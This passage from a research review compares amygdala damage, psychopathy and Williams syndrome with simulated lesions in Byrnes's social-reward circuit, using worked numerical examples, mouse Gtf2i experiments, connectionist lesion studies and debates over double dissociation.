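Other brain regions do not take over all the functions of an amygdala damaged early in life. Kazama and Bachevalier (2013), in *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage on Concurrent Discrimination Learning*, compared five monkeys with neonatal lesions and four with sham operations at ages four and six. The monkeys with lesions learned normally which objects came with food, but when one food lost its value, they failed to switch to objects that came with a different food. South African women with amygdala damage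 who keep investing with a partner who cheats them may have a similar problem, because in both cases behaviour does not follow the current value of the outcome.

### The lesion in Byrnes's circuit

Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem. He suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens contain many of the short-term predictors. In his model, the compassion / spite circuit and the innate reactions that the predictors learn to trigger are outside these regions. A simulated amygdala lesion should therefore delete predictors but leave the social drives in place, even though a patient's social behaviour changes.

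The best candidate for deletion is the predictor that raises arousal in response to sights and sounds. The concept finder should stay intact, since Byrnes guesses that it is outside the amygdala. He specifies in a footnote that compassion scales with the observer's own arousal, which the predictor affects and the concept finder does not. The lesion should therefore remove the learned part of A, the arousal term, in the formula social reward = C × A × F × P.

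Suppose anyone in view produces an innate arousal of 0.3, and experience adds 0.6 for a close friend and 0.1 for an acquaintance. If F is 0.5 and distress is −0.8 for both, relieving each person's distress is worth 0.4 × A.

| Person in distress | Intact agent | After the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Acquaintance | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

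The damaged agent still cares a little about everyone, but no more about its friend than about others. This matches the squeezing test, in which the women worked equally hard for everybody, but contradicts the sharing test, in which they distinguished between people more sharply than usual.

No single change to the formula explains the results of both the sharing test and the squeezing test. Additional, partial damage to the predictor might explain the sharing result. The people in that test were mostly absent, so the women had to respond to the thought of them, which also requires a predictor. If only the strongest associations still worked, close friends might still count while distant acquaintances no longer did. However, the squeezing test also involved people at different social distances, so the same damage should have produced a steep decline there too. The fault may lie in how the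 women compare a social reward with their own gain, which the formula leaves out.

The next table compares the agent with patients on other abilities.

| Ability | Agent without the arousal predictor | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Panic when short of air | Kept | Kept in all three tested |
| Learning to fear a signal | Lost | Severely impaired after complete damage, impaired after basolateral damage |
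| Recognising others' fear | Kept | S.M. needs to look at the eyes; the twins recognise it in voices; the South African women do better than usual |
| Knowing who is untrustworthy | Kept | Kept for written descriptions, lost for faces |
| Alarm at a snake in view | Kept | Missing in S.M. |

The first two rows support Byrnes's division between innate reactions and learned predictors, but only modestly, because other theories also distinguish a reaction from the learning that anticipates it. The third row fits if the concept finder is outside the amygdala, but to match S.M., the agent would also have to neglect its partner's eyes. Byrnes places the reflex that directs attention to people in the innate system, which the lesion spares, so he would have to add that people also learn to look at eyes because eyes excite them, and that S.M. lacks this excitement.

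S.M.'s visit to the pet store is the hardest case for Byrnes to explain. He thinks the brainstem has innate detectors for things like slithering snakes, and these should have alarmed S.M. even without the amygdala. He could plausibly reply that a calm snake in a keeper's hands does not trigger such a crude detector, or that people mostly learn to fear snakes. But the innate alarm itself might pass through the amygdala, in which case Byrnes has drawn the boundary between the two subsystems in the wrong place. Showing S.M. a fast-moving snake would help to distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

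A lesion that deletes a single predictor also cannot reproduce the heightened startle of the South African women. Byrnes says that both spiny neurons, like those of the striatum, and the cortex-like cells of the basolateral part can act as predictors, but he has not tried to specify them in more detail. A programmer would have to give the amygdala at least two components, one of which can restrain the other. If the programmer chose that arrangement to fit the women's startle, the match would be circular. The escape game might still test the model if the programmer settled the wiring beforehand and then checked whether the agent's startle rose only when escape was possible.

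### The comparison with psychopathy

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds that amygdala patients and people with psychopathy both tend to startle less under threat, sweat less before something unpleasant, and be worse at learning new fears and recognizing frightened faces. On these tests alone, a lesioned agent that matched S.M. would look like a reasonable model of psychopathy.

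But these tests measure fear, and a fearless person is not necessarily callous. S.M. told researchers that she had given her only coat and scarf to a homeless man in midwinter. Van Honk describes the South African women he knows as kind and sweet, and one of them was caring for two orphans when Kalenscher visited her. Neither of the German twins met the criteria for any psychiatric disorder. None of these observations comes from Hare's checklist, and some come from researchers who have known the patients for years. Still, researchers would be unlikely to miss callousness severe enough to count as psychopathy over decades of testing.

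Moral dilemmas provide more systematic evidence. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save many others. Healthy people frequently agreed, but the women refused even when thousands of lives were at stake. Some explained that causing harm "hurts too much", which suggests that they felt something for the victim. But caring about the one victim without responding to the thousands is not a normal kind of compassion.

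Losing the amygdala therefore does not seem to be enough to make someone psychopathic. In 2012 Caroline Moul, Simon Killcross and Mark Dadds suggested a more careful theory, that people with psychopathy have an underactive basolateral amygdala and a normal or overactive central amygdala. The South African women have an extreme form of this pattern, yet they recognise fear unusually well and refuse to endorse harm. Weak activity might have different effects from dead tissue, but a defence of the theory on those grounds would need to explain why.

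Timing could also matter. Psychopathic traits appear in childhood, whereas S.M. may have had some years with a working amygdala in which she learned to care about people. The monkeys with neonatal lesions come closest to testing this idea. They grew up fearful around other monkeys, which is not much like psychopathy, but nobody knows how to measure remorse in monkeys.

The amygdala may still contribute to psychopathy as one part of a larger fault. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, reports that people with psychopathic traits tend to have a smaller amygdala, but describes the relationship as complex. Dadds and colleagues found in 2006 that boys with callous traits recognise fear better when told to look at the eyes, as S.M. does. If S.M. also neglects people's eyes but is warm, this neglect cannot be sufficient for callousness either.

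Byrnes's theory has an advantage here because it need not predict that amygdala patients will be psychopathic. It attributes psychopathy to low arousal, and he thinks the locus coeruleus, a tiny cell group in the brainstem, is the main controller of arousal. This system seems to work in amygdala patients, since they can still panic. But his circuit also implies that they should care less about a close friend's distress than other people do, because the friend no longer excites them as before. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much effort patients will make to relieve the discomfort of a friend, and then of a stranger, sitting in the same room. Because that person is present, the patient would not have to respond to a mere thought, and the result would not depend on the predictors for absent people.

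## Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are about as open to strangers as S.M. is, but unlike her, many have intense fears of things unrelated to people. Their condition results from a known genetic deletion that is present before the brain forms, so any fault in a social circuit has been there throughout their learning about others.

### The missing genes and the social profile

Williams syndrome arises when one of a person's two copies of chromosome 7 lacks a short stretch of DNA. Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017) explain in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* that repeated sequences on either side of the stretch can misalign when egg or sperm cells form, causing the stretch to drop out. Early estimates put the loss at about 21 genes, while recent counts range from 25 to 28. The other chromosome still carries a copy of each gene, so the body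 generally makes less of the corresponding proteins rather than none. As a lesion, the deletion is therefore more like reducing the activity of about two dozen genes at once than removing a part.

Between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 20,000 people have Williams syndrome, according to *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*. Most of them have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, with fairly good speech and poor spatial skills.

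*Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* describes a questionnaire in which parents rated people with Williams syndrome as the most sociable of four groups and people with autism as the least. People with Down syndrome and people with no diagnosis fell in between. In 1999 Ursula Bellugi and colleagues showed 42 photographs of strangers' faces to 26 people with Williams syndrome and 26 others. According to *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms*, participants rated from −2 to +2 how willing they would be to strike up a conversation with each person in the street. Bellugi's team had adapted the task from one on which three patients with amygdala damage judged strangers too favourably, and the people with Williams syndrome did the same.

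People with Williams syndrome choose to approach untrustworthy faces more often than others their age, according to *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques*, and this tendency puts them at risk in daily life.

Faces hold the attention of people with Williams syndrome for unusually long. Deborah Riby and Peter Hancock tracked people's eyes while they looked at social scenes, and those with the syndrome spent more time on the faces than healthy people or people with autism did. *Typical visual search performance and atypical gaze behaviors in response to faces* cites experiments in which faces caught their attention no more strongly than usual, but they had difficulty looking away. They also do not seek out the eyes in particular. In *Williams syndrome: reduced orienting to other's eyes in a hypersocial phenotype*, 37 people with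 the syndrome lacked the usual tendency to look at the eyes sooner than the mouth, which was clear in a comparison group of 167.

People with Williams syndrome are mostly anxious about things other than social situations. In 2006 Ovsanna Leyfer and colleagues interviewed the parents of 119 children with the syndrome and found that about 54 per cent of the children had a specific phobia. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* reports that social anxiety is rare in people with the syndrome but that many are still isolated. They often struggle to keep up a two-way conversation and may rely on stock phrases.

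### Threatening faces and threatening scenes

In *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome* (2005), Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and colleagues examined whether brain activity reflects the split between social and non-social fear in Williams syndrome. They scanned people with the syndrome and normal IQs during two tasks: matching pictures of threatening faces, and matching threatening scenes without people, such as a burning building. The amygdala responded less to the faces and more to the scenes in these participants than in healthy people.

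If the amygdala were simply weak, it would respond less to both. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues suspected a problem with its regulation instead, because the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes with close links to the amygdala, also behaved abnormally. A later study gives their explanation a little support. It found that the fibres between the two regions were in poorer condition than usual, according to *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume*.

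However, Muñoz, Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2010), who included most of the original team, pointed out that the comparison was flawed because matching the faces had been harder than matching the scenes. A demanding task can itself reduce amygdala activity, so the weak response to faces might have reflected effort rather than a lack of alarm. Their follow-up again found a strong response to frightening scenes, and other groups have since found weak responses to frightened faces with different tasks. The contrast therefore looks real, although participants with normal IQs are not typical of the syndrome.

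Weak alarm may only partly explain the hypersociability of people with Williams syndrome. In 2009 Brian Haas and colleagues found that the amygdala in people with the syndrome responded less than usual to fearful faces but more than usual to happy ones. In the brain recordings reported in *Abnormalities in early visual processes are linked to hypersociability*, healthy adults responded more strongly to untrustworthy faces than to trustworthy ones within a tenth of a second, while people with Williams syndrome responded more strongly to the trustworthy faces, slightly later. Strangers may therefore seem both less dangerous and more appealing to them, and a simulation would have to model these two effects separately.

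### Racial and gender stereotypes

In a study reported in 2010, Andreia Santos, Meyer-Lindenberg and Christine Deruelle told children short stories about good or bad characters and asked which of two pictured people each story was about. White children usually pick the white person for the good character. The 20 children with Williams syndrome showed no such racial bias, but they assigned activities to boys and girls as stereotypically as other children did. Meyer-Lindenberg told Weaver, in *Children who form no racial stereotypes found*, that this was the first evidence that different stereotypes are "biologically dissociable". He argued that racial bias depends on social fear, which these children lack, while gender stereotypes do not.

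Critics doubted both the measurement and the explanation. In National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear*, the sociologist Aliya Saperstein said the results could not prove an absence of bias, partly because the test may measure what children know about society's stereotypes as well as what they feel. The children also had to choose one picture each time, so they could not say the story fitted both people equally. In The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome precludes racial bias, study finds*, another researcher said that racism is not necessarily mainly about fear.

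Children with an intellectual disability might guess more, and random guessing would also look like an absence of bias. Guessing is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because the children gave ordinary answers about gender and so evidently understood the task. However, gender stereotypes may be easier to learn, because children meet both sexes every day and adults constantly comment on the difference. Any moderate learning difficulty could then remove the weaker stereotype first. To support a claim about separate biological systems, the study would need a second group with the opposite pattern, or at least a group of children with the same IQ and normal social fear.

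### Four candidate lesions

Researchers have several explanations for the sociability. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* lists a stronger drive to interact, stronger emotional reactions, and a lack of social fear. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes an amygdala account and a frontal account. The frontal account holds that people with the syndrome want to approach others and cannot hold back. These explanations suggest four possible lesions in Byrnes's circuit, though the translation is this reference's own.

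The conspecific flag could be overactive, so that the agent attends to people too much. The friend-enemy value could be stuck at a positive number, as Byrnes has considered for an AI, so that everyone counts as a friend. The agent could be poor at learning which people are dangerous. Or it could learn this well but fail to stop itself from approaching them.

All four lesions make an agent friendly to strangers. Without a lesion, if a stranger is pleased to meet the agent (P = 0.8), arousal is 1, F is 0.4, and the flag is on for 40 per cent of the meeting, the social reward is 0.4 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.13. If the agent has learned a wariness of strangers worth 0.2, the total is −0.07 and it stays away. The table shows the effect of each lesion: the flag stays on throughout, F is fixed at 0.8, the agent learns only a quarter of the usual wariness, or it learns all of it but only a quarter affects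 its actions. The last two columns concern someone who has cheated the agent before, for whom F is normally −0.5 and wariness is 0.6.

| Lesion | Approaching a stranger | Reward from the cheat's delight | Wariness the agent feels towards the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.60 |
| Overactive flag | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Friend-enemy value stuck | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Weak learning of social threat | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
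| Weak inhibition | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.60 |

The agents' reactions to a known cheat distinguish the lesions far better than their reactions to a stranger. Only the agent with the stuck value takes pleasure in the cheat's good luck, and the agent with the overactive flag resents it more than a healthy agent does. The agent that learns threats poorly is calm when the cheat comes in. The agent with weak inhibition is as tense as a healthy one but more likely to approach. Experimenters could run the same test with people, using a rigged game to present one player as a cheat and measuring pleasure by facial muscle activity and alarm by sweating.

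Existing evidence counts against some of the candidates. An overactive flag should make faces catch attention faster, but faces don't catch the attention of people with Williams syndrome any faster than usual. A flag that switches on normally but switches off slowly would fit better, since people with the syndrome have trouble looking away from faces.

The frontal account has some anatomical support. *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, for example, reports fewer neurons per unit volume in part of the prefrontal cortex. People with the syndrome also have trouble with planning and self-control, as people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do. But people with attention deficits do not generally treat every stranger as a friend, which is a problem for the account. Weak inhibition may make the sociability harder to manage without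 causing it.

Weak learning of social threat fits the brain scans of people with the syndrome viewing threatening faces, and it would explain their missing racial bias if that bias depends on fear. It does not explain their strong reactions to happy and trustworthy faces, or why they learn better when the feedback is social, as the title of *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* reports. If they find friendly faces more rewarding than other people do, some part of the social reward must be stronger too.

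No researcher seems to have tested whether people with Williams syndrome enjoy an enemy's bad luck, so the hypothesis that their friend-enemy value is stuck remains open. A stuck value could help explain their isolation, because a companion who is equally delighted with everybody offers a friend nothing special. Poor conversation skills are a simpler explanation, but both could contribute.

The eye-tracking study also found that people with Williams syndrome moved their eyes unusually slowly from one point to another, which the researchers took as a sign of low arousal. This is difficult for Byrnes to explain whichever lesion one prefers, because he attributes psychopathy to low arousal, yet people with the syndrome are known for their empathy and warmth. He could reply that slow eye movements may reflect poor motor control, or that they are weak evidence about brief jumps in arousal. Measuring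 sweating or pupil size while a person with the syndrome watches a friend in distress would be a more direct test.

None of the four lesions produces the non-social fears seen in Williams syndrome. This need not count against them, because the deletion affects more than two dozen genes, some of which may act on other circuits. But a modeller who adds a second lesion to explain the phobias and a third to explain the poor conversation skills will soon have enough freedom to match almost any profile.

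### Extra copies of the same genes

The genetics of Williams syndrome allow a check that is not possible with psychopathy or amygdala damage. The error that deletes the stretch of DNA from one chromosome can also duplicate it on another, so some people have three copies of these genes, while people with Williams syndrome have one. If the amount of some gene product sets a single parameter of a social circuit, too little and too much of it should produce opposite social profiles.

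*Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* links duplication of the chromosome region deleted in Williams syndrome to social phobias, delayed language and frequent autism diagnoses. According to *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, people with the duplication tend to have high separation anxiety and weak expressive language, whereas speech is a relative strength in Williams syndrome.

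The size of the contrast is less certain. The review *The sociability spectrum* reports that over 90 per cent of people with the duplication receive an autism diagnosis. But when Bonita Klein-Tasman and Carolyn Mervis assessed affected children in person, they diagnosed autism in only about a fifth. A child too anxious to speak to an examiner can look autistic on a checklist, which may explain part of the gap.

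This check favours some candidate lesions over others. Suppose wariness of strangers is proportional to the number of gene copies. With two copies, wariness is 0.2, and the agent in the earlier example stays away from the stranger. With one copy, it is 0.1, and approaching is worth 0.03. With three, it is 0.3, and approaching is worth −0.17. Changing this one parameter therefore produces both an overfriendly agent and a socially anxious one. Stronger inhibition would also make an agent hold back.

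The friend-enemy value fits less well. Lowering it would make the agent spiteful, but people with the duplication are not described that way. A conspecific flag that rarely turned on would make the agent indifferent to people. That might fit some cases of autism, but people with a social phobia are acutely aware of others. The comparison therefore points towards social threat, provided that one parameter underlies both conditions.

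Researchers have used mice to look for the gene responsible. Mice have a matching stretch of DNA. Those bred without one half of it show more social interest than usual, while those bred without the other half behave normally with other mice but have cognitive problems. The sociability is therefore not just a by-product of cognitive problems. Unusually small deletions in patients point to GTF2I, a gene that helps control the activity of other genes.

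Martin and colleagues compared 15 mice that had only one copy of this gene with 14 normal siblings, and 10 mice that had an extra copy with 14 of their siblings. A mouse could press a lever to open a door and spend 15 seconds with another mouse on the far side of a wire grid. Each new visit required three more presses than the last. The researchers recorded the most presses each mouse would make for a visit before giving up.

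| Mice | Average highest number of presses | Normal siblings |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Gtf2i | 46.6 | 23.9 |
| Three copies of Gtf2i | 26.0 | 28.2 |

Mice with one copy of the gene worked almost twice as hard for company as their siblings. They also spent 138 seconds nose to nose with a visiting mouse, compared with 53 seconds for their siblings. An extra copy made no significant difference, though in one test the mice with three copies preferred a corner with another mouse to an empty one, which their siblings did not. This gene alone therefore does not pass the two-way test, but the experiment was small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the extra copy, calculated from the averages and the spread of the scores, runs from about 16 fewer presses to 12 more, so the experiment could have missed a considerable loss of interest in company.

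In a second experiment, the same mice could choose between a lever for company and one for sweetened milk. Mice with one copy made 41 per cent of their presses for company, compared with 26 per cent for their siblings. Most of this difference came from the milk, because the mice with one copy pressed for company slightly more often than their siblings (136 times against 113) but for milk much less often (198 against 330). They might value company more or food less, so the first experiment, which offered only company, is better evidence for a social drive.

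These mice resemble people with the syndrome only in their social behavior. They moved around an open space normally and kept to its edges as much as their siblings did, which suggests ordinary levels of anxiety. According to *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i*, mice with one copy of the gene also learn and remember normally. These results are expected if the lesion is specific to social behavior, and they suggest that the phobias and learning difficulties in people with the syndrome come from other missing genes.

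A neighbouring gene, Gtf2ird1, had also seemed a good candidate. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* reports that mice lacking the whole stretch of genes remained unusually sociable after Gtf2ird1 was restored. Extra Gtf2ird1 did not reduce social motivation either. Perhaps the social anxiety of people with the duplication requires extra copies of several genes together, in which case no single adjustment would reproduce it.

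Dogs provide a looser comparison. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues tested 18 dogs and 10 wolves raised by people, and recorded how much time each animal spent close to a human. The dogs were friendlier, and friendliness was associated with DNA insertions in GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, among other genes. The overlap with Williams syndrome is intriguing, but dogs and wolves differ at many places in their DNA, and it is hard to show with 28 animals that these insertions matter. Comparing more and less friendly dogs within one breed would be a better test.

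### A circuit that grows up damaged

All of these comparisons treat Williams syndrome as a normal social system with one part altered. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist who studied the syndrome for many years, rejected this view. In *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* (2002), she argued that adults with brain injuries tell us little about the infant brain, because their brains had already specialised before the injury, and this specialisation may itself result from development.

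Karmiloff-Smith opposed the assumption that one part of a mind can fail from the start while the rest develops normally. She and Michael Thomas named it "Residual Normality". *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, 2002) tested it on networks that learn the past tense. One network had 50 intermediate units and learned 500 invented verbs. Most followed a regular pattern, like "talk" and "talked", and the rest were exceptions, like "go" and "went". The researchers damaged the network either before or after its 5,000 passes through the verbs.

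| Damage | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | 80% removed: regular verbs fall to about 90% correct | 2.5% removed: regular verbs fall to about 90% correct |
| Noise in the intermediate units | Learning fails at a noise level of 0.2 | Still gets some verbs right at a level of 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30% correct |

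Whether early or late damage is worse depends on the type of damage. Losing connections is more harmful late, because the network loses knowledge it has already stored, whereas after an early loss it can build what it needs from the connections that remain. Noise is more harmful early, because the network never receives a clear example to learn from. Even when early and late noise left regular verbs at a similar level (90 and 87 per cent correct), fewer exceptions were correct with early noise (69 per cent, compared with 79 per cent with late noise).

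A second network had two routes from a verb to its past tense, a direct one and an indirect one through intermediate units. In the undamaged network, regular verbs came to depend more on the direct route and exceptions more on the indirect route. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its function, and performance declined somewhat on every kind of verb. Residual Normality failed because the undamaged route did not develop normally.

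Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) also simulated Williams syndrome in *Modelling language acquisition in atypical phenotypes*. An early report had claimed that people with the syndrome have trouble only with exceptions, as if they had lost a separate memory for irregular words. A larger study found that this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for delayed language, but a difficulty in applying the rule to new verbs remained. Two changes to the network before training could each reproduce this profile. One made its representations of speech sounds less alike, and the other added noise to the information about meaning. Simply slowing the network's learning did not reproduce it.

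Two quite different faults gave the same result in a far simpler task, so matching a social agent's behaviour to the syndrome may not identify the underlying fault. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith list further questions that modellers rarely answer, such as why they altered one parameter rather than another, and whether the change can reproduce the variation among affected people rather than just the average.

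Temple and Clahsen (2003), in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children*, replied that no developmental disorder had been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental architecture, and that the available evidence favoured Residual Normality. They also interpreted the two-route network differently, noting that damage to the indirect route left regular verbs almost unharmed, as one would expect if each route had its own job. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answered that they considered Residual Normality unlikely but not impossible, and that anyone who relies on it must provide evidence from children as they develop.

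They do name conditions under which the undamaged parts would develop normally. One is that the parts do such different work that none can replace another. For example, a part of the brain that identifies objects cannot take over from one that tracks where they are. Byrnes's innate signals may meet this condition, because nothing in his circuit could easily replace arousal or the friend-enemy value. His learned predictors probably do not, because an agent that cannot learn to feel wary of a cheat may learn to avoid cheats by reasoning about them. A test in adulthood could then miss the fault.

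Development may matter even more for a social agent than it did for the verb networks. The damaged networks still received the same list of verbs, but a child who approaches everyone has different experiences from a shy one. Strangers smile at her more, adults supervise her more closely, and other children may tire of her. A simulation in which partners behave the same way towards every agent would leave out these effects. In their commentary on the 2002 article, Gert Westermann and Denis Mareschal add that an undamaged model must develop realistically before researchers can learn anything about children from its damaged version. A social agent would therefore need to become wary of strangers at a plausible stage, as human infants do late in their first year.

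Martin and colleagues suggest reducing Gtf2i only in adult mice, which could show how much of the sociability depends on growing up with the deletion. If those mice also begin to work harder for company, the gene affects how a finished social circuit runs, and a lesion made after training would be a fair model of its effect. If they do not, the sociability depends on how the circuit formed. Development mattered in a similar way in monkeys, in which losing the amygdala in infancy caused a social fear that losing it in adulthood did not.

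## What the cases share and what a match proves

Psychopathy, amygdala damage and Williams syndrome all affect how people treat others, but researchers have given very few tests to all three groups. The table lists the results that come closest to a common set of tests. "Not found" means a search found no comparable result, though one may exist.

| Test | Psychopathy | Amygdala damage | Williams syndrome |
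|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable distance from a stranger | Slightly shorter in cold-hearted volunteers | Much shorter in S.M. | Not found |
| Judging strangers' faces | Ordinary | Too favourable after nearly complete damage | Too favourable |
| Others' fear in faces | Recognised somewhat less well | Recognised badly by some patients, unusually well by others | Spotted much as usual |
| Fear of things other than people | Perhaps reduced | Missing in S.M., strong in the South African women | Strong |
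| Startle under threat of a shock | Weaker when attention is elsewhere | Weak in some patients, strong in the South African women | Not found |
| Learning from losses | Poor when also pursuing a reward | Poor in the South African women | Not found |
| Concern for people in distress | Weak unless someone asks for it | Apparently normal | Apparently strong |

No row has the same abnormal result in all three groups. Two of the groups judge strangers' faces too favourably, but psychopathic offenders seem not to. In *Trust and distrust*, Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2005) asked offenders with and without psychopathy how trustworthy men's faces looked, and the two groups' answers did not differ. Both groups trusted a face less when they saw more anger in it. An agent that became callous because everyone looked safe to it would therefore be a poor model of psychopathy.

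Psychopathy and amygdala damage do both seem to go with a preference for standing closer to other people. In *Don't stand so close to me*, Vieira and Marsh (2014) tested 46 healthy volunteers at Georgetown University with the method Kennedy's group had used with S.M. People who scored higher for cold-heartedness preferred to stand closer to the experimenter (correlation −0.29). When the two approached each other with eye contact, the most cold-hearted quarter chose an average of 67 centimetres and the least cold-hearted quarter 98. The two middle quarters chose 71 and 80 centimetres, so the gap comes more from the least cold-hearted people standing far away than from the most cold-hearted standing close. S.M. chose 34 centimetres, about half the distance of the most cold-hearted quarter.

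The reasons may differ too. S.M. seems to stand close because closeness does not alarm her. Among the volunteers, though, a score that partly measures fearlessness had no clear relation to distance. Vieira and Marsh speculate that callous people may prefer to have others within arm's reach, where aggression is easier.

A single specification that reproduced all three profiles, each from one lesion, would pass a much harder test than one that reproduced only one profile. The first lesion would have to reduce concern without affecting judgements of faces, the second would have to distort those judgements without affecting concern, and the third would have to make strangers attractive to an agent that still strongly feared other things. All three lesions would start from the same intact agent, so a change that improved the match to one profile could worsen the match to another. For example,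 a modeller who explains psychopathy by low arousal cannot also use low arousal to explain the warmth of people with Williams syndrome.

Requiring single lesions may be too strict. People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about two dozen genes, and S.M. has lost parts of the amygdala with different functions. A correct circuit could fail the test because the condition involves several faults. A modeller could reasonably limit the prediction for Williams syndrome to social behaviour if they set that limit before the first run.

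### One symptom, many causes

Standing too close has several possible causes. *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala* reports, as its title indicates, that damage to the temporal lobe on one side of the brain can alter personal space even when it extends outside the amygdala. Asada, Tojo and colleagues (2016), in *Reduced Personal Space in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found that autistic people preferred shorter distances from others than non-autistic people did. The autistic participants also stood closer to a coat rack with clothes on it, so their preference may not be specific to people.

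Approachability judgements are just as ambiguous. *Situational Context and Perceived Threat Modulate Approachability Judgements to Emotional Faces* lists abnormal judgements in autism, schizophrenia and Williams syndrome, and after amygdala damage. A lesioned agent that approaches everybody could therefore resemble any of these four groups. The agent's reaction to an angry partner would be more informative than its reaction to a neutral one. People normally keep further away from angry faces, and *Social processing distorts physical distance perception* reports that this effect is weaker in people with more psychopathic traits.

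The opposite problem arises when damage produces no symptom. A patient may have found another way to do the task, or a second fault may cancel the first. One form of such cancellation is the Sprague effect, in which one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or completely restores it.

The effect is easy to produce in the simplified version of Byrnes's circuit. In the Williams syndrome example, meeting a stranger was worth 0.13 to the intact agent and wariness subtracted 0.2, so it stayed away. Reducing wariness to 0.05 raises the total to 0.08, and the agent approaches. Reducing arousal to 0.3 as well lowers the value of the meeting to 0.04 and the total to −0.01, so the agent stays away again. It passes the test for wariness of strangers despite having two damaged parts, so a person who passes might have an intact circuit or a badly damaged one.

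Patients also differ from one another, and averages can hide this. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that researchers may average patients' results only if the damage is the same in every relevant respect. Otherwise the average may not describe any of the patients. For example, if S.M. and the South African women were in one group, their opposite reactions to threat would cancel out, and an agent with ordinary fear would match the average.

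Caramazza's rule would be hard to apply to psychopathy, where symptoms vary and nobody can inspect the damage. But comparing agents only with single patients is also risky, because researchers study unusual patients more. A better comparison would include how much patients vary. If patients with one diagnosis vary widely on a test, copies of the agent with different training histories and degrees of damage should too.

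### Breaking a computer chip

Even perfect knowledge of the damage may not reveal what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

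Jonas and Kording damaged each of the chip's 3,510 transistors of one type, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first picture of each game. They forced each transistor's input high so that it stayed switched on, although they describe this as removing the transistor. In the terms used for Byrnes's circuit, they clamped the transistors rather than removing them, and a transistor stuck off might have had different effects.

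| Result of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the total.)

The transistors in the last row carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need at start-up and another does not. The row could be read as showing that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". With a fourth game, the list of specialised transistors would probably change.

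It is easy to make the same mistake with a lesioned social agent. Suppose that cutting one connection stops it from giving food to its partner but not from fetching food for itself. The connection might carry concern for the partner, or it might carry something more general that only giving requires, such as the ability to stop halfway through an action. More games would help to distinguish these explanations, but only if they isolate one operation at a time. Jonas and Kording make the same point about their chip, writing that the lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made it repeat a single calculation.

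Jonas and Kording's result is less damaging to a test of Byrnes's circuit than it may seem, because they began without a theory and hoped to get one from the lesions. They say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be reasonably easy to test, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known in advance that processors contain them. Byrnes offers such a hypothesis. The difficulty Jonas and Kording foresee is the enormous number of other hypotheses, many of which could pass the same test.

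*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* made a related argument more than 20 years earlier with a much simpler electrical system. It concluded from systematic lesions that a double dissociation in a modular system typically will not reveal what the modules are.

### What double dissociations prove

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955. Karl Lashley had found that rats could still run a simple maze after losing up to half of the cortex, but had serious trouble with a complex one after losing more than 15 per cent. To rule out the possibility that damage impairs one task more than another only because it is harder, Teuber required two patients with damage in different places. He called the double dissociation "conclusive proof" of specific function.

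In 2001 Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone argued that researchers look for dissociations because they already assume that the mind consists of modules. No fixed rule determines which patients count as pure cases. When a patient turns out to have additional problems, researchers can always look for a purer case or propose another module, so the list of modules grows and the assumption is never tested.

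Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, replied that the critics were attacking a rule that hardly anyone follows. In his view, researchers ask which theory best explains a double dissociation, as scientists do with any other evidence, rather than deducing modules from it. Networks such as Plaut's, which produced a double dissociation without separate modules for the two abilities, therefore add a competing explanation but do not invalidate the method. Davies also rejects the idea that double dissociation has a special logic, because no data, including reaction times, can guarantee an explanatory theory.

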